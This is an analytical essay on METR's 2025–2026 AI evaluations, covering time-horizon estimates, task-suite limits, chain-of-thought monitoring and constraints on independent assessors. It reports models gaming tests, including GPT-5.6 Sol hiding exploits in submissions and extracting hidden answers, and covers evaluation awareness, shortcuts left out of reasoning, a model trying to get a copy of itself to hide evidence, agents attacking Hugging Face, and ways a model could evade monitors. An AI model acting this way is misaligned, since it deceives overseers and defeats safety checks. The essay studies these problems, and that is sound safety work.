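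This also helps to explain why the logistic curve for Opus 4.5 is so much flatter than the one for a constant failure rate. If some 40-hour tasks suit a model, it will complete them fairly often, so its average success rate on long tasks won't fall as sharply as it would with a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines whether one can use such data to infer the chance of failure at each point within a task, which would be much better evidence about planning. Its results from METR's data hold only under several assumptions, including that the spread of task difficulty doesn't change with length. The estimate can also be wrong if human completion times are inaccurate or if METR removed tasks because of how models did on them. METR has published two sets of runs, but 155 tasks appear in both, so finding the same pattern in each set isn't independent confirmation.

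### The January 2026 suite and its ceiling

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The estimates shifted considerably, as the table shows for four models. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

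| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-4, late 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |

When METR added long tasks, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon narrowed, but it still ran from under three hours to over twelve. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

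METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. It compared five models on the original tasks using the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old. The differences were small compared with the width of the confidence intervals, which suggests that the switch had little effect on the results. The comparison doesn't show how much better a newer model might do with a different harness.

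The suite began to run out of difficult tasks almost immediately. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly everything up to eight hours, the estimate depends on a few longer tasks, most of which nobody has timed, and one changed result can move it a long way. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative, though Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

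By then, choices that had once hardly mattered were changing the results. In March, Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), described a mistake in how METR had kept its fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

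More long tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of specialist time. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, even if every attempt succeeded. By the time the results were in, some of those tasks might be too easy for new models.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into a different problem, because the model often cheated. On the January suite, METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR had considerably more access than an ordinary customer, who can use a model only as a black box. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness.

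METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

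| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Excluding improper successes roughly halved METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.4. For Sol, the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval for Sol's middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work, while the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours.

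Each way of handling cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have been able to but taken a shortcut because one was available. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have revealed most about the model's time horizon. The true horizon could also be below 11.3 hours, because any cheating that reviewers missed would still count as success.

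METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. A model's raw reasoning can help reviewers recognise a cheat and understand how the model carried it out, but it doesn't show how the model would have done if it had attempted the task properly. To find that out, METR would have needed to close the loopholes or give clearer instructions, then run the tasks again. METR suspected that the wording of its tasks and prompts affected how often models cheated.

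The cheating is some evidence of planning. A model that puts an exploit into an early submission, reads what comes back and uses it in a later submission is taking a series of dependent steps towards a goal. METR usually scores successful cheating as a failure at the software engineering task. That makes sense for measuring useful work, but it discards information that someone worried about sabotage would want.

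To judge Sol's abilities, METR fell back on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This was probably the best available guess, but a trend is poor evidence about whether a particular model departs from it. The benchmark scores also came from OpenAI, so an outside test meant to make readers less dependent on the company's figures relied on them itself.

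### Whether the trend holds up better than the estimates

Most people use METR's chart to see how fast AI is improving, and two analyses from late 2026 suggest that it is better suited to this than to measuring the exact horizon of one model.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve $f$,

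$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. A second version also allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. They fitted both to METR's data and checked their predictions on groups of tasks that they had held back. Both did better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold.

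This changes the results mainly for models of the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that their estimates of ability, $\alpha_j$, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly once both were on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for reading off each model's horizon in hours.

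Doubling a task's length from 100 to 200 hours may not add as much difficulty as doubling it from 5 to 10. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, a small improvement in a model could look like an enormous jump in its time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's original method wouldn't reveal this, but a plot of each task's difficulty against its length would. In some fields, the time a task takes people is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak connection between that time and models' success in video understanding and across a broad range of paid work.

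*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focused on errors in the human times. METR treats each time as exact, even if it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because METR averages only the times of those who finished, and the others would have needed longer.

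The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. It is easy to see why for the simplest kind of error. If every human time is too short by a factor $c$, every true horizon is $c$ times its estimate, and

$$\log_2(c\,h_{50}) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h_{50}.$$

On a logarithmic chart, this moves all the points up by the same distance and doesn't change the slope. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given its hardest tasks to its most capable people, and asked METR for the data needed to check. If METR did assign tasks that way, the recorded times for long tasks are too low compared with those for short ones, and true progress has been faster than the chart shows.

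These results come from varying the analysis while keeping the set of tasks fixed. METR's revision in January changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, so the choice of tasks may matter more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

A well-supported past trend may also not continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the January data. They described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR has favoured an exponential trend because it fitted AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because there was no sign of a slowdown. This is good evidence against a slowdown having already happened, but it can't rule out a slowdown or an acceleration that begins next year.

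### Smaller tests and longer tasks

By autumn 2026, METR was judging new models from a handful of difficult tasks. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten working days of access, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend, and used five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a set of conceptual arguments to test reasoning about ideas.

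A speed contest can measure improvement for longer than a task with a pass mark, because a model that already passes can still improve by training the network faster. But five tasks cover a very narrow range of work, and a model could do well on the speed contest because its developer had trained it on similar problems.

METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in a similar way. In a November summary, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results are easy to check. METR based this judgement mainly on the NanoGPT contest and on what Anthropic had said in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. This is much less precise than a horizon in hours, but after the experience with Sol it is arguably a more honest way to report the result. It also relies more on the developer's own account.

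METR then published a broader update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with evidence from its tests of public models. The rest of the title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

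That figure is broadly consistent with the older measurements. Growth at that rate from December 2025 to September 2026 would take Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 30 hours. That rate is about twice the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and would mean nearly sevenfold growth in the ten months since the report appeared. Safety arguments that rely on the report's judgement of long autonomous work are therefore badly out of date.

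### Work that needs judgement

The November results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, they rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, links this gap to how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

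Press accounts of the evaluation-design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR as placing newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if METR set the bar below the standard of an evaluation its staff would use. But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement, which contradicts "borderline above". METR's quoted wording deserves more weight than a summary of it, and it suggests that models have improved a lot but are still marginal.

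This matters for planning because someone has to choose a long project's goal before anyone can plan its steps. A model might be able to complete a week of well-specified programming but still choose a poor experiment to spend a week on. METR's original suite measured only whether models could carry out well-specified work. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish even with the new tasks. Scoring such work takes expert time, and experts can disagree.

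Developers can compare models' results on such tests with their results on employees' actual work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models less capable on real tasks from its staff than on METR's tasks, which are easier and more verifiable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% success, projections based on METR's chart gave a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

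The direction of this gap is believable, since it fits METR's finding that models do worse on messy tasks, but its size is much less certain. Naam compared the companies' figures with projections rather than with horizons that METR had measured. The projections start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and convert that score into hours. They also concern the 80% horizon, which METR's method estimates poorly. Real assignments may include some that nobody could complete as written, an objection that Naam addresses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon.

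Naam's argument is therefore stronger against using METR's hours to predict how a model will perform in an office than against the tests themselves. A model that completes a week-long programming task under METR's conditions has shown that it can sustain that much work, with later steps depending on earlier ones, when the goal is clear and the result is easy to check. An outsider who wanted to measure how often it does the same with a vague request from a colleague would need the requests, the attempts and a record of whether the colleague accepted the result, all of which the developer holds.

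## Whether written reasoning reveals a model's plans

A model's chain of thought might show how it meant to finish a task, which matters more to someone worried about sabotage than a test score showing whether it finished. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

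Researchers disagree about how far to trust a model's written reasoning. Some argue that a hard plan takes more steps than a model can work out silently, so the model has to work through it in the chain of thought, where an evaluator can read it. Others point to experiments in which models left out or misstated what had led them to an answer.

### Why a long plan should leave a written trace

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, a limit researchers call its depth. To solve a complex problem, it writes down an intermediate result and then uses it as input.

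Most language models pass each token through a fixed number of layers, $L$. A layer can use what the model computed for earlier tokens, but only the results from the layers below it. The model therefore gets at most $L$ dependent steps before it has to write something down. Every token it writes goes back in at the bottom and allows another $L$ steps, so after $n$ written tokens the longest possible sequence of dependent steps is

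$$S(n) = (n+1)L.$$

A model with 100 layers could take 100 dependent steps without writing any reasoning, and about 200,000 if it wrote 2,000 tokens. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro consistently used about 47 reasoning tokens per step in Blocksworld, which is consistent with the model using written reasoning to take more dependent steps.

The limit doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can read the plan, because a model could write its notes in a form only it can use. It also might not need to work out a plan at all. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) objected that the model could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's evaluations making this obvious. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. But if training had given a model the habit of loosening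 any check on its own work, the model could weaken a company's safeguards over months without ever writing down a plan.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) held a cautious version of the first view. They thought monitoring the chain of thought for an intention to misbehave was promising, but would miss some misbehaviour and might stop working as developers changed their models.

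### What models write when they use a clue

Much of the case against trusting written reasoning goes back to two papers from 2023. One of them, by Turpin and colleagues, compared similar questions that differed in a feature meant to bias the answer, according to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The feature affected the models' answers but didn't appear in their chains of thought.

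Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when it trained models in environments with flaws that allowed a high score without doing the task. According to its summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the models learned to exploit the flaws but in most cases almost never mentioned this in their written reasoning. Training models to make better use of their reasoning made it more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off.

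One commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* accepted these results but disputed their implications, arguing that the hints and exploits were so simple that a model could act on them without writing out any reasoning. The commenter was more hopeful that written reasoning would reveal plans that require many dependent steps, such as working out how to strike without getting caught.

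METR tested that distinction in August 2025, in an experiment summarised in its *Progress Report* (2025). It gave models questions they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and some clues were harder to use than others. A model can copy the answer from a simple clue without mentioning it, but a harder clue might require several steps of arithmetic to get the answer. When models needed their chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that they were using one.

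For planning, this suggests that an evaluator might never see a model decide to sabotage a training run, because that decision could be quick, but would probably see it work out how to get altered data past a colleague's review. However, METR had the advantage of knowing which questions came with a clue. An evaluator searching a day's worth of reasoning for an unknown plan wouldn't know where to look.

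Monitoring also requires less of the text than explanation does, because some sign of the clue is enough to set off an alarm, even if the model gives a false reason for its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating the chain of thought as an explanation, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them this way, including 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Someone who wants to know whether a model solved Blocksworld by searching or by following a memorised procedure needs an explanation, and METR's experiment doesn't show that the text provides one.

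### How METR read GPT-5's reasoning

METR used the method when it evaluated GPT-5 that summer. It had three weeks and could read the model's reasoning in some of its assessments. It estimated a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. That estimate would have meant little if the model had been deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR ran a monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If the runs were independent and the monitor never missed a case, the 95% upper limit on the sandbagging rate would be about $3/789$, or 0.4%. But monitors do miss cases. OpenAI's own deception monitor, which also reads the chain of thought, caught 84% of the deceptive conversations in an internal test.

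The reading also exposed many runs in which GPT-5 had cheated. Ordinary scoring would have counted these as successes. In separate work that year, METR concluded that models cheated even though they recognised that users didn't want them to, which nobody could have learned from the scores.

METR's staff also found, when they read GPT-5's reasoning by hand, that the model sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly named the task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge in one run, but guessed the wrong test or organisation in others.

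This evaluation awareness makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 on more than 4,600 samples designed to bring out deception, and the model acted deceptively in about 4% of them, compared with 8% for o3. GPT-5 showed signs of evaluation awareness less often in the runs where it acted covertly, so it may have behaved better when it suspected a test. This is only a correlation, and the model often went ahead with a scheme after considering that it might be in a test. When it acted covertly, it wrote out deceptive reasoning first, which supports the case for reading a model's written reasoning.

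In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR worried that further training might simply make models better at evading monitors. It said a traditional evaluation before release couldn't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

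### The assurance checklist

Written reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is reassuring only if nothing in training taught the model to leave those signs out. METR couldn't tell from the reasoning whether training had done this, so it asked OpenAI to respond to a checklist. The system card summarises OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
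| Training hadn't encouraged the model to hide relevant information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research wasn't a large jump over existing models | METR's measurements matched the trend expected from the increase in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was less monitorable than METR would assume |
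| METR's results agreed with the evidence OpenAI's researchers had | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance |

METR said this background gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. It used the background, the model's written reasoning and its measured abilities to judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about what it could do. But METR hadn't used rigorous countermeasures, and it thought a sufficiently capable model could undermine tests like these. It expected to need stronger methods, perhaps including fine-tuning, as models approached dangerous levels of ability.

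For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, OpenAI answered a longer checklist. It added that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model couldn't perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. For GPT-5, OpenAI had said that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance, but this time it said that it had shared any such technique with METR. METR said that it hadn't verified the answers and had assumed they were true. It found no evidence of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, but called its own evidence weak.

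### Why METR needed to know how the models were built

METR got more information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that these models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so reading that reasoning was likely to catch harmful plans.

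METR measured how well the companies' models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the written reasoning could be. Such tests can't rule out that a model sometimes reasons at length without writing it down, because it might do so on some other task. The companies' information about architecture ruled this out by showing that none of their most capable models could carry out a long chain of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. An ordinary user can't see how many layers a model has or whether information can loop back by some route other than the text.

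METR also relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If they had, a readable chain of thought might show only that the model had learned to write readable text.

The architecture finding soon needed another look. In September 2026, Kahn reported that part of GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", which runs data through the same layers more than once. If $m$ of the layers run $r$ times each, the number of dependent steps a model can take before writing rises from $L$ to

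$$L + (r-1)m.$$

If 40 out of 100 layers ran four times each, for example, the limit would rise from 100 steps to 220. That is still far below the 200,000 steps available after 2,000 written tokens, so a little looping wouldn't let a model hide a long plan, though a great deal of looping might.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn they mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI admits that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating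 things in its chain of thought, which supports some of the concern.

Pachocki also predicted that monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and his company's research has since supported this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models built on better base models did more without writing. OpenAI measured the quality of the base model by its perplexity,

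$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token of a text before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Developers have always tried to lower this number, so ordinary progress makes silent reasoning stronger. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

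In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of this link. draganover asks every frontier developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how perplexity relates to its models' time horizons without written reasoning. This would be useful for assessing planning because it would show roughly how much work a model can do before an evaluator should expect to see any of it in the text.

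### Training that changes what a model writes

A developer can also damage the chain of thought by accident and then give an evaluator an honest but mistaken assurance. Google, for example, accidentally penalized shortcuts mentioned in written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa disclosed in October 2026. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report.

Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. As training went on, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

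If the 26% figure reflects the number of shortcuts, the model went from 100 shortcuts, 11 of them silent, to 126 shortcuts, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking only the suspicious words would have thought cheating had dropped by more than half.

Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. The shortcuts were probably much simpler than a long plan, so the result doesn't show that a penalty could hide a long plan. It does show that an evaluator would need to check the training setup rather than rely on a company's statement that it never intended to train the reasoning.

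Evaluators also want to know whether a model could disguise its reasoning. A common test is to instruct the model to write its chain of thought in a certain way, such as without using a particular word. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models were bad at following such instructions. A model that fails this test would probably also be unable to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

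Several findings weakened that reassurance. In April, METR fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples, and their average success on unfamiliar tasks of this kind rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Cheng later pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than that of any model current in October. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also increase this control.

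Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The reward uses mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

the amount by which reading the chain of thought $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $Y$. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reason to learn how to fool one. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But a chain of thought can predict what a model will do without revealing why. A model could describe every step of a delivery route accurately and leave out the reason it chose to pass through a particular city.

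### Plans in a model's internal activity

An evaluator who doesn't trust the written reasoning could look for the plan in the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selected the rhyme "rabbit" before it began writing the line. That result is consistent with the argument about depth, since selecting a rhyme takes few enough steps that a model can do it without writing them out.

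Similar studies of open models have had mixed results, and neither they nor Anthropic's experiment tested for a plan that unfolds over hours. An evaluator looking for "rabbit" already knows the concept and which line it should affect. A plan to sabotage a training run might involve dozens of concepts, and the model could keep parts of it in notes and files. To show that the model was following such a plan, the evaluator would have to find the relevant activity, change it and see the model's later actions change to match.

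In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from seeking a complete account of how models work, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress, and Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools might reveal a plan that the chain of thought leaves out, but finding nothing wouldn't be strong evidence that the model had no such plan.

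### What an outsider can repeat on a closed model

Outsiders can repeat nearly all of these experiments on open-weight models because they have the full reasoning and the weights. With a closed model, most of the checks require the developer's cooperation.

| Question | With an ordinary account | What the developer would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Does a planted clue change the answer? | Yes | Nothing |
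| Does the model reveal the clue in its reasoning? | Only if it survives in the summary | Raw chain of thought |
| How much can the model do without written reasoning? | Only if users can switch reasoning off | A version with reasoning off |
| Can the model control what it writes in its reasoning? | No | Raw chain of thought |
| Does the reasoning show sandbagging or evaluation awareness? | Only if it survives in the summary | Raw chain of thought and facts about training |
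| Did training penalise the reasoning? | No | Training records |
| Could the model reason at length in silence? | No | Details of the architecture |
| Does internal activity contain a plan that affects later output? | No | The ability to read and change internal activity |

If a summary mentions the clue, the model probably used it, but a missing clue doesn't show that the model ignored it, because the model may have left it out of its written reasoning or the summariser may have cut it.

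The most promising check for an independent tester is to measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Gould, Ward and colleagues have done this for frontier models with more than 30,000 questions. Testing planning this way takes care, because a model that writes out a plan action by action can use the first actions as notes for the later ones. A tester could instead use delivery problems with only one valid solution, ask for a single action from late in the plan, and add cities until the model fails. The largest problem it solves would give a rough idea of how much planning it can do without written reasoning. But the tester would have to be sure that switching off the visible reasoning had also stopped the model from reasoning in hidden text, and with a closed model only the developer can confirm that.

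## Whether outside assessors can publish what they find

A developer that tells an evaluator how its model reasons usually does so in confidence. The public benefits only if the evaluator can publish a conclusion and enough of the evidence for others to weigh it. In 2026, the companies that gave outside evaluators access also limited what those evaluators could examine and publish. Readers therefore have to consider how the published text would have differed if the findings had been worse.

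METR carried out three such assessments that year. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November and estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

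| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Strongest internal models with raw chain of thought; non-public information on abilities, internal use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers; no use of the main model | Internal data, a private version of Anthropic's risk report, about 15 interviews |
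| Time | Covered 16 February to 16 March | Six days on site for three people | Eleven weeks for the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Company's right to approve the text | None | None mentioned, but OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone | None mentioned; METR could share its main conclusions freely |
| Company's right to redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work | Any non-public information |
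| What METR disclosed about redactions | Only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | Agreed wording where they occurred, and a statement that nothing else important was missing | That most of the key evidence was missing, with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss |

A right to approve a report gives a company more control than a right to redact it, because the company can block the report or hold out for a milder conclusion. If the company can only redact, it has to let the conclusion stand, though it can remove the facts that would persuade people. Companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement because earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

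### Companies that could leave without notice

For the Frontier Risk Report, each company gave METR its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response, for accuracy or to add information.

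Until a company had approved the release of any non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would keep the withdrawal secret. This could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose that a share $q$ of companies would receive an alarming finding, that a share $w$ of those would leave because of it, and that nobody else would leave. The share of alarming findings among the companies that remain is

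$$\frac{q(1-w)}{1-qw}.$$

If one in five companies would receive an alarming finding and half of those companies withdrew, readers would see alarming findings at about 11% of the remaining companies instead of 20%. The four named companies all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

The option to leave probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for a process that none of them had tried before. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, although the agents couldn't make these deployments very hard to shut down. This finding wasn't especially flattering, but all four companies stayed in after METR had written its private reports, which is some evidence against the idea that only favorable findings get published.

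METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

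METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, but an assessor with nothing to lose might have investigated the claim further. The lack of comparisons matters more to readers interested in planning. METR had access to four companies' strongest models at the same time, yet its report doesn't show which of them planned best.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

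The Anthropic assessment took nearly 140 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's staff reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

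If a model's abilities grow twice as fast, a six-month-old result from a planning test is about as out of date as a year-old result used to be.

Part of the estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

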